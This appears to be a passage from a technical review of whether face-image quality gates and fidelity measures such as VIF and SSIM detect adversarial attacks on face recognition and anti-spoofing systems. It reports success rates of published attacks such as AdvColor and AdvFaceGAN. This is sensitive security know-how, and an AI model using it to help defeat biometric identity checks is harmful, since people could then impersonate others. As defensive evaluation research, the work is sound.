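| Gain of 1.2 | 4 | 1.09 |
| Gain of 0.8 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Added noise of variance 4 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Gain of 0.5 | 25 | 0.66 |

Three of these have the same mean squared error but very different VIF values. The noise has a standard deviation of only 2, compared with 10 for the signal, but it lowers VIF much more than a 20% cut in contrast does, and almost as much as halving the contrast.

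VIF isn't strictly a percentage, because a gain of 1.2 takes it above 1. Sheikh and Bovik consider this a strength, because a moderate boost in contrast often makes a picture look better. They altered a standard test photograph in three ways, each producing about the same mean squared error. VIF was 1.10 for the version with stretched contrast, 0.07 for the blurred version and 0.10 for the JPEG version.

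A VIF above 1 is a problem for some uses. Netflix uses VIF as one component of its video score, VMAF, and *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020) describes how sharpening and contrast changes can raise that score even when overdone. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) examines this weakness further. Li's remedy is to cap $g$ at 1, so VIF cannot exceed 1. The cap would also make sense in studies of attacks, because without it a contrast boost in one part of a face can offset noise in another.

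### How to read a reported VIF

VIF predicts human ratings of image quality well for ordinary damage such as blur. Sheikh and Bovik tested it on 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, with 20 to 25 people rating each image. After they fitted a curve relating each measure to the ratings, the correlation was 0.949 for VIF and 0.826 for PSNR, an older measure based on mean squared error. For blur, VIF's typical prediction error was 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.8 for PSNR. For white noise, the errors were almost equal, at 2.5 for VIF and 2.6 for PSNR. White noise is probably the closest of the five kinds of damage tested to the pixel-level noise in many attacks, so VIF may add little to PSNR for those attacks.

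The fitted curve used the logarithm of VIF because equal steps in VIF don't correspond to equal steps in perceived quality. A VIF of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the picture looks 80% as good, let alone that it keeps 80% of the information needed to identify the person.

The value also depends on the version of VIF. In the example, I set $n = 2$, but Sheikh and Bovik chose $n$ by trying different values, and their prediction error was lowest when $n$ was about 0.1.

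With $n = 0.1$, the added noise in the table gives a VIF of 0.47 and the halved gain gives 0.80, which reverses their order. The right $n$ also depends on the scale of the pixel values. VIF also varies with the size of the detail being compared. The original tests used only the finest subbands, while Netflix's version gives a separate value for each of four scales. When Li sharpened a video frame, its VIF was 0.76 at the finest scale and 0.999 at the coarsest. Two papers that each report "VIF" may therefore have measured different things.

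Sheikh and Bovik also computed VIF from brightness alone. An alteration that changed only colours, without changing any pixel's brightness, would score exactly 1, so VIF could miss colour changes in an attack that uses make-up or coloured light.

VIF also depends on which parts of the face are damaged. Edges and texture contain most of the information, so eyes, eyebrows and hair count for more than smooth cheeks. Suppose half the coefficients in an image come from textured areas with $S = 100$ and half from smooth skin with $S = 1$, and again let $n = 2$. Noise of variance 4 on the skin alone destroys 62% of the information there, but the skin held less than a tenth of the total, so VIF for the whole image is still 0.94. Sheikh and Bovik show that VIF can also be computed window by window to give a map of the damage, which would reveal the loss on the skin.

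### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Attack papers also use three other full-reference measures. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For ordinary images with pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

in decibels. Higher values mean smaller differences, but the formula ignores what kind of difference it is.

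The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window on average brightness, contrast and structure, where structure is essentially the correlation $r$ between the two windows. An identical copy scores 1. In one of Li's examples, a video frame with its contrast raised evenly had a PSNR of 24.4 decibels, which would usually suggest substantial damage, but its SSIM was 0.987 and its VIF was between 1.05 and 1.07, depending on the scale.

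SSIM and VIF are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2008), in *Unifying Analysis of Full Reference Image Quality Assessment*, show that VIF's predecessor, the Information Fidelity Criterion, rises and falls with SSIM's structure term when both are applied to subbands. The one-coefficient formula shows why. The predecessor had no visual noise, so $n = 0$, and the fitted line gives $g^2 S = r^2\,\text{Var}(d)$ and $v = (1 - r^2)\,\text{Var}(d)$. Hence

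$$\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g^2 S}{v}\right) = -\log_2(1 - r^2),$$

which depends only on the correlation. VIF differs because it includes visual noise and divides by the information in the original, but a paper that reports both high SSIM and high VIF has offered less than two independent pieces of evidence.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures the distance between the network's internal responses, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Lower values mean greater similarity. This resembles comparing embeddings, but the network isn't the face matcher, and two images that are close in one network may be far apart in the other.

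### Why high fidelity doesn't mean an unchanged output

None of these measures uses the matcher's output. PSNR and VIF depend on how strong an alteration is and how it relates to the picture, but a model's response also depends on how the alteration relates to what the model has learned.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it multiplies each pixel by a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ and adds up the results. A 112 by 112 image has 12,544 pixels. If every pixel goes up or down at random by one brightness level, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about $\sqrt{12{,}544} = 112$. If every change instead has the same sign as its pixel's weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 12,544. The second alteration has about 112 times the effect, but both have a mean squared error of 1 and a PSNR of 48.1 decibels. Their VIF values would also be similar if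 the two patterns had a similar grain and neither was correlated with the picture, because the formula uses only the variance of the added noise. Real recognition networks are far more complicated, but they can also be much more sensitive to some patterns than to others.

An alteration can also lower VIF with little effect on the matcher. In the worked example, halving the contrast gives a VIF of 0.66, but a matcher trained on dim photographs may produce almost the same embedding as before. So neither a high nor a low VIF shows whether an alteration harms the matcher.

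Cao and colleagues report a VIF of 0.8338 between images before and after a simulated attack. This is evidence that much of the visual information survived, but we can't tell from it whether the images would pass a quality gate.

### Can a gate do without the original?

A quality gate normally receives one new image. If somebody has altered it, the gate has no original to compare it with, so it can't compute VIF in the ordinary way. Researchers can, because they made the adversarial image themselves and still have the original.

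A passport photograph or enrolment picture would be a poor reference image, because VIF compares coefficients at matching positions, and two unaltered photographs of one person differ in expression, lighting, pose and hair. If the fine detail in two such photographs has a correlation of 0.3, with $S = 100$, $n = 2$ and equal contrast in both, then $g^2S = 9$, $v = 91$ and VIF is about 0.02. Adding noise of variance 4 to the new photograph leaves VIF at about 0.02, because ordinary differences between the photographs lower it far more than the attack does.

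A system could also keep the frame that its own camera took and compare it with the file that later reaches the matcher. This could reveal tampering in between, although a digital signature would do so more reliably unless the system itself compresses or resizes the image on the way. The comparison wouldn't help against adversarial glasses or make-up, because they are already in the frame the camera takes. It also wouldn't help with an uploaded file if the operator doesn't control the camera.

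In *Image Quality Assessment for Fake Biometric Detection* (2014), Galbally, Marcel and Fierrez apply full-reference measures to a single image by smoothing it slightly and comparing it with the smoothed copy. The idea is that real and fake samples lose different amounts of quality when smoothed. They calculate 25 quality measures for each image, including VIF, PSNR, SSIM and a few that need no reference. A classifier trained on real and fake samples then uses all 25 to classify the new image.

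Galbally and colleagues tested the method on irises, fingerprints and faces, and describe the overall results as highly competitive with other detectors of the time. The face attacks were presentation attacks that used printed photographs, or pictures and videos on screens. The results support using image quality to detect copies of faces, but they are much weaker evidence about adversarial images, because photographing a print or a screen degrades the whole picture in ways that a digital alteration need not.

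The VIF formula suggests that a self-referenced comparison responds to how much detail the input contains. Suppose smoothing halves the gain and adds no noise for every image. With $n = 2$, a detailed area with $S = 100$ has a self-referenced VIF of 0.66. If a copy of the face has lost fine detail and $S$ is only 10, the value falls to 0.45. A gate can use this difference, but the self-referenced value no longer measures how much of an original survives.

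Adding noise of variance 4 to the detailed area before the smoothing lowers ordinary VIF, computed against the true original, from 1 to 0.73. The self-referenced value rises only from 0.662 to 0.665, because the noise counts as a little more detail. On smooth skin with $S = 1$, the same noise raises it noticeably, from 0.29 to 0.39, but a gate that rejects only low values would treat this as an improvement. A real smoothing filter removes fine grain more strongly than broad edges, so the value could fall instead. A classifier like the one Galbally and colleagues used can learn to respond to unusually high or low values if its training data include similar alterations.

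## How do quality scores change when the attack targets the matcher?

Nobody seems to have published face quality scores for the same photographs before and after an attack on the matcher. Searches of preprints found no study that used SER-FIQ, MagFace, CR-FIQA, LightQNet or OFIQ (the free reference software for the international standard on face image quality) to score faces altered to change who they match. The searches could have missed work that appeared only in journals or conference proceedings.

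The gap extends to every form of attack on the matcher: small pixel changes, privacy filters that people apply to their own photographs to avoid recognition, generated edits such as make-up, and patches. The experiment wouldn't be hard, because attack researchers already have the original and altered versions of every photograph and would only need to run a quality model on each. *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality* (2021) describes a test of four quality methods, including MagFace and SER-FIQ, on people wearing ordinary face masks, and researchers could run the same test with adversarial patches. Cao and colleagues measured LightQNet scores, but their attack targeted the anti-spoofing model.

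### SER-FIQ scores that belong to the deepfake

Some papers about protecting photographs use SER-FIQ, but they study defences against deepfakes and don't supply the missing measurement. In these defences, somebody alters a photograph $x$ slightly before posting it, so that a deepfake generator $G$ fails when it uses the protected version $f(x)$. This involves three images: the original $x$, the protected photograph $f(x)$ and the deepfake $G(f(x))$.

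Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared seven such defences against eight generators, mainly on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They list a SER-FIQ-based score among their measures of visual quality, which they assess on the deepfake, $G(f(x))$. A low score means the deepfake came out badly, which is what the defender wants. The score does not measure the quality of $f(x)$, the picture that a quality gate would receive if somebody uploaded it.

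The protected photograph and the generated picture can differ greatly. *Location Matters* (2026) presents a defence that changes only 5% of a photograph's pixels and leaves it nearly indistinguishable from the original. With one of the test prompts, a face detector failed on 93% of the generated pictures. The paper reports SER-FIQ for these generated pictures and counts lower values as better protection. For the protected photographs, it reports SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS (a learned measure similar to LPIPS), all of which compare the photograph with its original.

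### What attack papers mean by quality

Papers on hiding faces from recognition mostly use "quality" to mean fidelity. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software package for testing such methods, defines visual quality as how well the altered image preserves the original's appearance. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), SSIM is the most common quality measure, at about 30%, followed by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images, at about 25%. The survey mentions SER-FIQ as a way to judge how recognisable an altered face is.

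*FLUID* (2025) explains that it did not use face quality scores because they mostly reflect how easily a recognition model can process an image, and its aim was to assess how realistic its faces looked to people. That is sensible for a study of realism, but it leaves out how easily a model can process the faces, which is the property a quality gate depends on.

For privacy filters, *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares a new filter with seven others on 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, using five measures that all require the original photographs. How filters compare can also depend on the measure. The filter in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) has a lower SSIM than two make-up and diffusion-based filters but a better FID. Neither result shows which filter's pictures would pass a quality check.

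When an attack uses a generated edit, the edit itself may also affect the quality score. *ErasableMask* (2024) compares its adversarial faces with faces that have the same attribute edit but no adversarial alteration. This isolates the effect of the adversarial alteration, but a gate receives the whole edited picture. Suppose the edit lowers the quality score by 0.10 and the adversarial alteration lowers it by another 0.02. A study with this design would report a fall of 0.02, but the score at the gate would fall by 0.12.

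A few studies use no-reference measures, which score an image without comparing it to an original, as a gate would have to. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to LPIPS and to NIQE, a measure of how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs. NIQE isn't a face quality score, and a strict NIQE threshold, though acceptable for building a benchmark, would reject too many unattacked images to work as a passport gate. When Wei and colleagues used one to select photographs for their benchmark, it cut the collection from about 20.58 million images to 8.69 million, rejecting 58% of images that nobody had attacked, even though they had already removed heavily blurred pictures.

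*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) scores altered photographs with CLIP-IQA, a general no-reference quality measure on which higher is better. Three attacks scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.22. In a study with 72 participants, 34.5%, 61.1% and 74.1% of ratings for these attacks, respectively, called the artefacts clearly noticeable (4 or 5 on a five-point scale), compared with 7.4% for unaltered photographs. The automatic scores and the human ratings put the attacks in the same order. But these attacks target face-swapping software, and CLIP-IQA doesn't predict recognition accuracy. The three scores alone also can't show how much each attack changed the photographs' quality.

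The visibility of an alteration doesn't always predict how an automatic measure will respond. Wei and colleagues show one face altered by several methods and measure how well software can still recover the person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour. On a scale where 1 means no loss, a visibly noisy alteration scored 0.80 and an invisible one 0.57. This is a single example, and the software measures pulse rather than image quality, but it is a reason not to assume that an invisible attack leaves a quality score unchanged.

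### Why SSIM can't give a gate pass rate

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for attacks on the matcher. It tests two dodging attacks. The first, MI-FGSM, is a standard method that can change every pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255. The second, from the team's earlier work, concentrates the changes where they have the most effect. The team also made a second version of each attack that accounts for the matcher's alignment step.

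The table gives their results for 1,000 photographs from FFHQ, a collection of portraits. Dodging success is the share of altered photographs that a matcher no longer links to the unaltered version, averaged over four matchers.

| Attack | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | FID | Dodging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.641 | 26.18 | 0.318 | 91.5 | 24.4% |
| MI-FGSM, alignment considered | 0.633 | 25.87 | 0.297 | 100.0 | 74.6% |
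| Concentrated | 0.890 | 28.25 | 0.112 | 38.9 | 86.0% |
| Concentrated, alignment considered | 0.893 | 28.34 | 0.107 | 34.9 | 98.2% |

The two versions of MI-FGSM have almost the same SSIM, but one succeeds three times as often as the other. The concentrated attack stays much closer to the original image and succeeds more often than either. So similarity to the original poorly predicts an attack's effect on the matcher, and there is no reason to think it predicts the effect on a quality model any better.

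It is tempting to read an SSIM of 0.890 as "would probably pass a gate" and 0.641 as "would probably fail". To see why neither follows, write the score after the attack as the score before it plus a change:

$$Q(x_{\text{adv}}) = Q(x) + \Delta.$$

The attacked image passes if $Q(x) + \Delta$, its original quality score plus the change caused by the attack, reaches the threshold $t$. SSIM doesn't measure $Q(x)$, because a perfect copy of a terrible photograph has an SSIM of 1. It doesn't measure $\Delta$ either, because a pattern that lowers SSIM may leave the quality score unchanged, and one that barely lowers SSIM may change the score a lot. In an invented example, two photographs have quality scores of 0.80 and 0.55, and the threshold is 0.50. An attack lowers both scores by 0.10 and leaves both images with an SSIM of 0.890. The first passes with 0.70 and the second fails with 0.45.

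A photograph's quality score before the attack may also be related to whether the attack succeeds. Babnik and colleagues based their quality method, FaceQAN, on the assumption that adversarial noise moves the embedding of a poor photograph more easily than that of a good one. If so, attacks will succeed more often on photographs that already had low scores. A researcher who scored only the successful attack images would then find a low average even if the attack had changed no scores.

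There is also the question of where in the picture the alteration lies. Parlayıcı and colleagues report that the matcher's aligned crop covers 60.7% of the photograph. If we treat SSIM as a plain average over the picture, and the concentrated attack left everything outside the crop untouched, the average inside it would be

$$\frac{0.890 - 0.393 \times 1}{0.607} = 0.82.$$

If the alteration were spread evenly, the average inside would be 0.89. A quality model that receives only the face would get a more damaged image in the first case than in the second, though the published figure is the same.

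Fitting a curve that converts SSIM into quality scores for one attack, one quality model and one set of photographs would require the quality scores themselves, and anyone who has those can count how many images pass. FID is even less useful here because it describes a whole set of images rather than each one.

### Patches and make-up

SSIM can stay high even when a small area of the image changes a lot. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) compares a wide range of impersonation attacks on faces from LFW. In the selection below, an attack succeeds if a recognition model the attacker had no access to matches the altered face to the target person.

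| Type of alteration | SSIM | Mean squared error | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise (C&W) | 99.5% | 1.4 | 7.1% |
| Pixel noise (MI-FGSM) | 89.5% | 36.3 | 97.6% |
| Patch over the eyes and nose (AT3D) | 89.6% | 348.7 | 84.9% |
| Eye make-up (Adv-Makeup) | 97.4% | 56.7 | 20.1% |
| Full make-up (DiffAM) | 82.4% | 1,367.0 | 65.6% |

The pixel noise and the patch have almost the same SSIM, but the patch has nearly ten times the mean squared error. The noise is a faint pattern across the picture, while the patch is an obvious object on the face, so quality models probably don't all treat them alike. Eye make-up has a larger mean squared error than the pixel noise, but it has the second-highest SSIM in the table because it leaves most of the picture alone.

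A patch may lower a quality score for reasons unrelated to the attack. The software for the EU's Entry/Exit System checks for dark glasses, for example, and might flag a patch across the eyes as a pair. If so, the gate would be rejecting the face because the eyes were covered, and an equally adversarial pattern that left them visible might pass. A fair test would therefore compare the adversarial patch with both the bare face and an ordinary patch of the same size in the same place. A test of adversarial make-up would similarly need a comparison with the same person wearing ordinary make-up.

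### AdvFaceGAN and acceptance at enrolment

Huang et al. designed AdvFaceGAN to attack staff attendance systems that let employees submit their own photographs for enrolment, a case where a quality check ought to matter. An employee submits an altered face that resembles both the employee and an outsider. If the system accepts it, the outsider can later pass as the employee, while the employee continues to use the system normally. The image serves the same purpose as a morph, but AdvFaceGAN produces it by adding a computed pattern to the outsider's photograph. Because the employee uploads the image as a file, it bypasses the camera's anti-spoofing checks.

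An image like this may have to pass an administrator's inspection, a software quality check, and a comparison with photographs of the employee that the system already holds. Huang et al. tested only similarity comparisons. They state that the images can pass an administrator's inspection, but they report no trial with human reviewers and didn't compute a face quality score.

As evidence on appearance, they report an average SSIM of 94.0% and a PSNR of 32.0 decibels, which meet their rules of thumb for a visually similar picture (above 92% and 30 decibels). But an administrator at enrolment doesn't have the outsider's unaltered photograph for comparison. The administrator has to judge whether this one picture looks like an acceptable photograph of the employee, which SSIM doesn't measure.

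The similarity tests are more informative. Huang et al. used 10 source faces and 100 target faces, and compared each altered image with its source and target faces using commercial services from Aliyun, Tencent and Face++. They set the threshold at which each service is meant to mistake two strangers for the same person once in 10,000 comparisons. The table includes Sibling-Attack, a strong earlier method that isn't designed to preserve any resemblance to the source.

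| Service | AdvFaceGAN: matches target | AdvFaceGAN: matches both | Sibling-Attack: matches target | Sibling-Attack: matches both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 79.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 16.5% |
| Tencent | 76.5% | 58.4% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| Face++ | 89.8% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 51.5% |

Requiring a match with both people cuts Sibling-Attack's success rate on Aliyun by 65.5 percentage points, but AdvFaceGAN's by only 17.2, because AdvFaceGAN was trained to produce images that resemble both. At the looser threshold of one error in 1,000, AdvFaceGAN matched both people in 80.3% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the service.

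This is good evidence that the altered faces can satisfy two similarity checks at once, but it doesn't show how many would pass a quality check. Huang et al. used aligned faces of 112 by 112 pixels, so an enrolment system that requires a high-resolution portrait might reject them for their size alone. Such a rejection wouldn't show whether the system would also reject larger images made with the same attack. Their proposed remedy doesn't involve quality scores. They suggest that systems take a live photograph at registration instead of accepting an uploaded file, because their attack currently works only on digital files.

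### The gate and the matcher may see different pixels

Even if a study did score attack images, readers would need to know which version of each image the quality model received, because detecting, cropping, aligning and resizing the face can each weaken or remove the alteration before the image reaches the matcher.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested how preprocessing affects attacks on 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people. They used the recognition model ArcFace both to create and to test the attacks, and varied only the preprocessing, with seven face detectors and four interpolation methods (ways of calculating the pixels of a smaller image). The interpolation method had little effect on attack success, but the detector had a large effect. The dodging attack LowKey succeeded on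 nearly every image when the attacker and the recognition system used the same detector. When one used MediaPipe and the other used OpenCV, success fell to 22%, but it was 95% when the two detectors were swapped. The effect of a mismatch therefore depends on which side uses which detector, as well as on how much the detectors differ.

Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step, which Croft and colleagues had left out of their experiment by using photographs that were already aligned. They examined how 13 published privacy methods had been evaluated and found only one that aligned faces as deployed systems do. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph or a rough crop of the face. When the team tested the same altered files as whole photographs and as aligned crops, MI-FGSM's success rate was 54.8% on whole photographs and 24.4% on aligned crops, while the concentrated attack's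 fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer recognition models not used to create the attacks, MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9% and the concentrated attack's from 75.5% to 35.1%.

In a separate breakdown, MI-FGSM lost roughly 31 percentage points, mostly because of resampling. Cropping off part of the alteration accounted for less than 5 of those points. The aligned crop shows the face 1.28 times larger than the shrunken whole photograph does, so the system calculates its pixels from different positions in the file. MI-FGSM's pattern depends so closely on those positions that moving them by half an output pixel cut its success against one model from 66.0% to 10.5%. The concentrated attack consists mostly of broader patterns and lost at most 3.5 points on any model in the same test.

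A test on the commercial service Face++ suggests that aligned crops are the more realistic choice. MI-FGSM succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with predictions of 13.0% from aligned crops and 72.0% from whole photographs. Operators still shouldn't treat alignment as a defence, because both attacks became far more successful, or stayed highly successful, once the team took alignment into account when creating them (first table).

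A quality gate adds another preprocessing path. If the gate scores a shrunken version of the whole photograph and the matcher uses an aligned crop, 39% of the area the gate scores never reaches the matcher. The two models also sample the face differently, which can make the gate wrongly accept or reject an image.

The alteration may survive in the gate's version of the image but not in the matcher's. An embedding-based quality score might then drop sharply for an image that the matcher would still recognise correctly, and the gate would appear to stop an attack that would have failed anyway. Alternatively, the alteration may work in the matcher's crop but fade in the gate's version, so the quality score stays close to that of the original. TIP-IM could behave this way. It was the only method in a survey by Parlayıcı and colleagues that aligned faces, and it succeeded on 42.9% of aligned crops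 but only 17.8% of whole photographs.

To measure the joint success rate, an evaluator has to give each model the input it would receive in the real system. This includes running the face detector again on the altered photograph, because Parlayıcı and colleagues found that their concentrated attack moved the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels. Reusing the original landmarks would give both models a crop that the real system would never produce.

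Sometimes the detector finds no face in the altered photograph, so there is no crop to score. Parlayıcı and colleagues count this as a successful dodge, because a system can't match a face it can't find. A researcher studying quality gates would have to decide whether to leave these images out or count them as rejections. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 attack images and 720 of the other 900 pass the gate. The pass rate is 80% if the missed images are left out and 72% if they count as rejections.

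## Do attack images pass when a whole pipeline is tested?

Only one published study seems to have run attack images through an anti-spoofing model, a quality gate and a matcher in turn. Cao and colleagues released it in July 2024 and call their attack AdvColor. A brief search found no replication from 2025 or 2026 and no similar test that includes a quality gate.

AdvColor changes the lighting on pictures of faces so that the anti-spoofing model accepts them as live. The attack doesn't need to fool the matcher because the pictures, like ordinary prints, show the person being impersonated.

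### How the test worked

The pictures came from Replay-Attack, a collection of 1,300 videos of 50 people that includes attacks using printed photographs, phone screens and high-definition screens. For the anti-spoofing stage, Cao and colleagues used a popular model called CDCN++. Its AUC was 98%, which means it rates a random live face as more genuine than a random fake 98% of the time. LightQNet, a small network that predicts quality from the picture alone, scored the images, and a free face recognition library matched the faces.

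Most experiments were simulations, in which software altered the image files. Some versions of the attack targeted only the anti-spoofing model. Others were adaptive attacks, also designed to keep the LightQNet score high, and a weight controlled how much the score counted.

### With and without attention to quality

Cao and colleagues chose the weight in a tuning test on 50 pictures. The table shows four of the six weights they tried. The third column is an average over random changes in brightness, framing and blur, like those a camera might introduce.

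| Weight on quality | Mean quality score | Conditions in which the anti-spoofing model was fooled | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3326 | 91.3% | 29% |
| Lowest tried | 0.4791 | 88.5% | 78% |
| Chosen | 0.5644 | 85.2% | 94% |
| Highest tried | 0.5802 | 81.0% | 95% |

The attack that ignored image quality fooled the anti-spoofing model most often, but it got through the whole pipeline far less often than the others. With the chosen weight on quality, the attack's success against the anti-spoofing model fell by about six percentage points, while its success against the whole pipeline more than tripled. So the later stages made the attack harder, but only slightly for an attacker who prepared for them.

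The effect was in the same direction but smaller in a second comparison, which used 200 pictures and left out the random changes. When the attack ignored quality, it had a mean score of 0.3814 and an overall success rate of 72%. When it took quality into account, these rose to 0.5652 and 97%, but the average number of queries also rose, from 34 to 76.

Ignoring quality therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by 65 percentage points in one comparison and 25 in the other. The two attacks that ignored quality had mean scores only 0.05 apart, but one succeeded 29% of the time and the other 72%. Many images may have scored close to the gate's threshold, so a small shift in quality moved many of them across it. The random changes may also have made faces harder to match, which would lower success even without a gate. The sample of 50 is also small. The published figures are not enough to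 separate these explanations.

### What the main test measured

The main test used 200 pictures, with the random changes and the chosen weight. The anti-spoofing model accepted the pictures as live faces in 0.32% of conditions before the attack and 86.76% after it. The mean quality score fell from 0.6062 to 0.5946. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) was 0.8338, and overall success was 94.38%.

The starting score of 0.6062 is for the pictures before the change of lighting, which were already presentation attacks, so the fall of 0.0116 is a difference between attack images. Cao and colleagues report no scores for live faces, so we can't tell whether LightQNet scored the fakes lower than real people. But the starting score suggests that a picture of a face can do well on a quality measure designed for recognition. In this pipeline, the anti-spoofing model was the part that reliably rejected the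 unaltered pictures, and AdvColor was designed to defeat it.

The effect also varied around the mean. In a plot of the scores before and after the attack, most pictures lost a little and a few gained. Cao and colleagues suggest that the random changes made some faces brighter. If so, the gains may come more from better exposure than from anything adversarial.

Whether an image passed the gate depended only on LightQNet. Cao and colleagues calculated VIF afterwards from the original pictures.

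### What is the 94% a share of?

Cao and colleagues define overall success as a share of only the images that got past both the anti-spoofing model and the gate, so the 94% would measure the matcher alone. But elsewhere in the paper they count rejection at any stage as a failure and present the 94% as the success rate against the whole pipeline, which would make it a share of all the attack images.

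The arithmetic gives some support to the written definition, because something seems to be missing from the denominator. Each of 200 pictures is worth half a percentage point, so no number of successes out of 200 gives 94.38%, though 168 out of 178 would. The figure can't be a share of all the random conditions either, because only 86.76% of those fooled the anti-spoofing model. Similarly, the tuning test's reported 29% is impossible out of 50, since 14 successes would be 28% and 15 would be 30%.

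However, across all the simulated and physical results, overall success never exceeds the share of images that fooled the anti-spoofing model. This must be true if the overall rate counts every attack image. Under the written definition it would be somewhat coincidental, although images that do badly at one stage may well do badly at the next.

If the 94% is a share of all the attack images, the gate rejected at most 6% of them, but if it is a share of only those that passed the gate, the gate could have rejected any number. Suppose, for example, that the gate rejected 22 of the 200 images and the matcher recognised 168 of the remaining 178. The overall success rate would be 94.38% by the written definition, but only 84% of all the images would have succeeded.

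Knowing the gate's threshold would help, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives it. If success does cover all the images, we can at least put a ceiling on it. In the 200-picture comparison where the attack ignored quality, 72% succeeded, so at least 72% must have scored at or above the threshold $t$. No score is below zero, so the mean must be at least $0.72t$, and

$$t \leq \frac{0.3814}{0.72} \approx 0.53.$$

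That threshold is below the mean score of the fake pictures before anyone changed the lighting. A threshold this lenient would let through most pictures of ordinary quality, fake or genuine. A stricter one might have stopped more attacks, but it would also have rejected more genuine users, for whom the study has no figures. Under the written definition, we can't infer anything about the threshold from this calculation.

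Even with a clear denominator, the overall success rate would combine the effects of the gate and the matcher. The gate may reject a low-scoring image that the matcher couldn't have recognised anyway. Isolating the gate's effect would require running the same images with and without it, and Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Why the rival attacks scored so badly

Cao and colleagues also ran four attacks from research on general image classification, each in two versions. These had mean quality scores from 0.14 to 0.36 and overall success rates from 1% to 47%. The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that a quality gate works well against ordinary pixel attacks and that AdvColor is an exception, although it appears to.

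Attacks of this type normally change each pixel only slightly. A change of lighting alters pixels much more, so Cao and colleagues raised the limits on the rival attacks to make the comparison fair. But changes of equal numerical size can damage a face to very different degrees. New lighting changes neighbouring pixels together and leaves the features recognisable, whereas the rival attacks, with their raised limits, produced stripes, patches and other obvious patterns. Their low scores may therefore result from the raised limits, and we can't tell from them how the same attacks would score at their usual strength.

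The table compares some of the rivals with the two versions of AdvColor that leave out the random changes. Rivals marked "total" limit the combined size of all the changes, and those marked "largest" limit the change to any one pixel.

| Attack | Mean quality score | Fooled the anti-spoofing model | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvColor, quality considered | 0.5652 | 100% | 97% |
| AdvColor, quality ignored | 0.3814 | 100% | 72% |
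| RayS (total) | 0.3643 | 100% | 47% |
| Ilyas (total) | 0.2998 | 79% | 1% |
| RayS (largest) | 0.2266 | 100% | 29% |
| Triangle Attack (largest) | 0.1423 | 26% | 6% |

None of the rival attacks was designed to keep the quality score high, so the fair comparison is with the version of AdvColor that also ignored quality. Its mean score was only 0.017 above that of the better RayS version. Most of AdvColor's quality advantage appeared when the attack took the score into account, and nobody tested the rival attacks with the same change.

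The success rates don't follow the quality scores closely either. One version of the Ilyas attack had a mean score of 0.2998 and succeeded 1% of the time, while one version of RayS had a lower mean score, 0.2266, and succeeded 29% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, the Ilyas images looked completely different from the original faces. A matcher comparing them with the original person would probably reject them whatever their quality, so these failures shouldn't be attributed to the gate.

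When Cao and colleagues added the random changes, none of the rival attacks fooled the anti-spoofing model, so a quality check placed after that model would have received none of their images.

### Real prints and commercial systems

In the physical test, Cao and colleagues photographed printed pictures of faces under altered lighting and passed the photographs to the same pipeline. Under normal lighting, the anti-spoofing model accepted 7% of the prints. In the best physical setting with altered lighting, it accepted 96%, the mean quality score was 0.5825 and overall success was 88%. These results are close to the simulated ones, so the attack also works when the images are captured by a real camera. But this was the best of several settings, so an attacker should expect less than 88% success on average. If the 88% figure also follows the written definition, at most 84% of all photographs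 (96% of 88%) got through.

A worse camera position reduced both quality and success. In another test, Cao and colleagues reused three kinds of lighting on different pictures and took 100 photographs for each combination of lighting and camera position. Mean quality scores fell from 0.49–0.52 in the better position to 0.37–0.44 in the worse one, and overall success fell from 52–87% to 24–42%. Much of the protection came before the quality gate, since the share of photographs that fooled the anti-spoofing model also fell, from 77–95% to 42–60%. The drop in both quality and overall success is also consistent with the gate rejecting badly captured prints.

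The strongest counter-evidence comes from two commercial anti-spoofing systems, which Cao and colleagues call Company A and Company B. Because access was limited, they couldn't tune the lighting to either system. They took 500 photographs under randomly chosen lighting, of which 53 (10.6%) fooled Company A's system and 16 (3.2%) fooled Company B's.

Cao and colleagues credit part of this resistance to rules about how the photograph is taken. For example, a system may require the picture to include the area around the face, which can expose the edges of a sheet of paper. Company B's system was also very sensitive to the lighting at the site and often rejected photographs before they reached its anti-spoofing model. This is similar to what a quality gate does, and some gates, including the software for the EU's Entry/Exit System, explicitly check for bad lighting. So a commercial system with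 strict capture rules may be much harder to attack than the laboratory pipeline.

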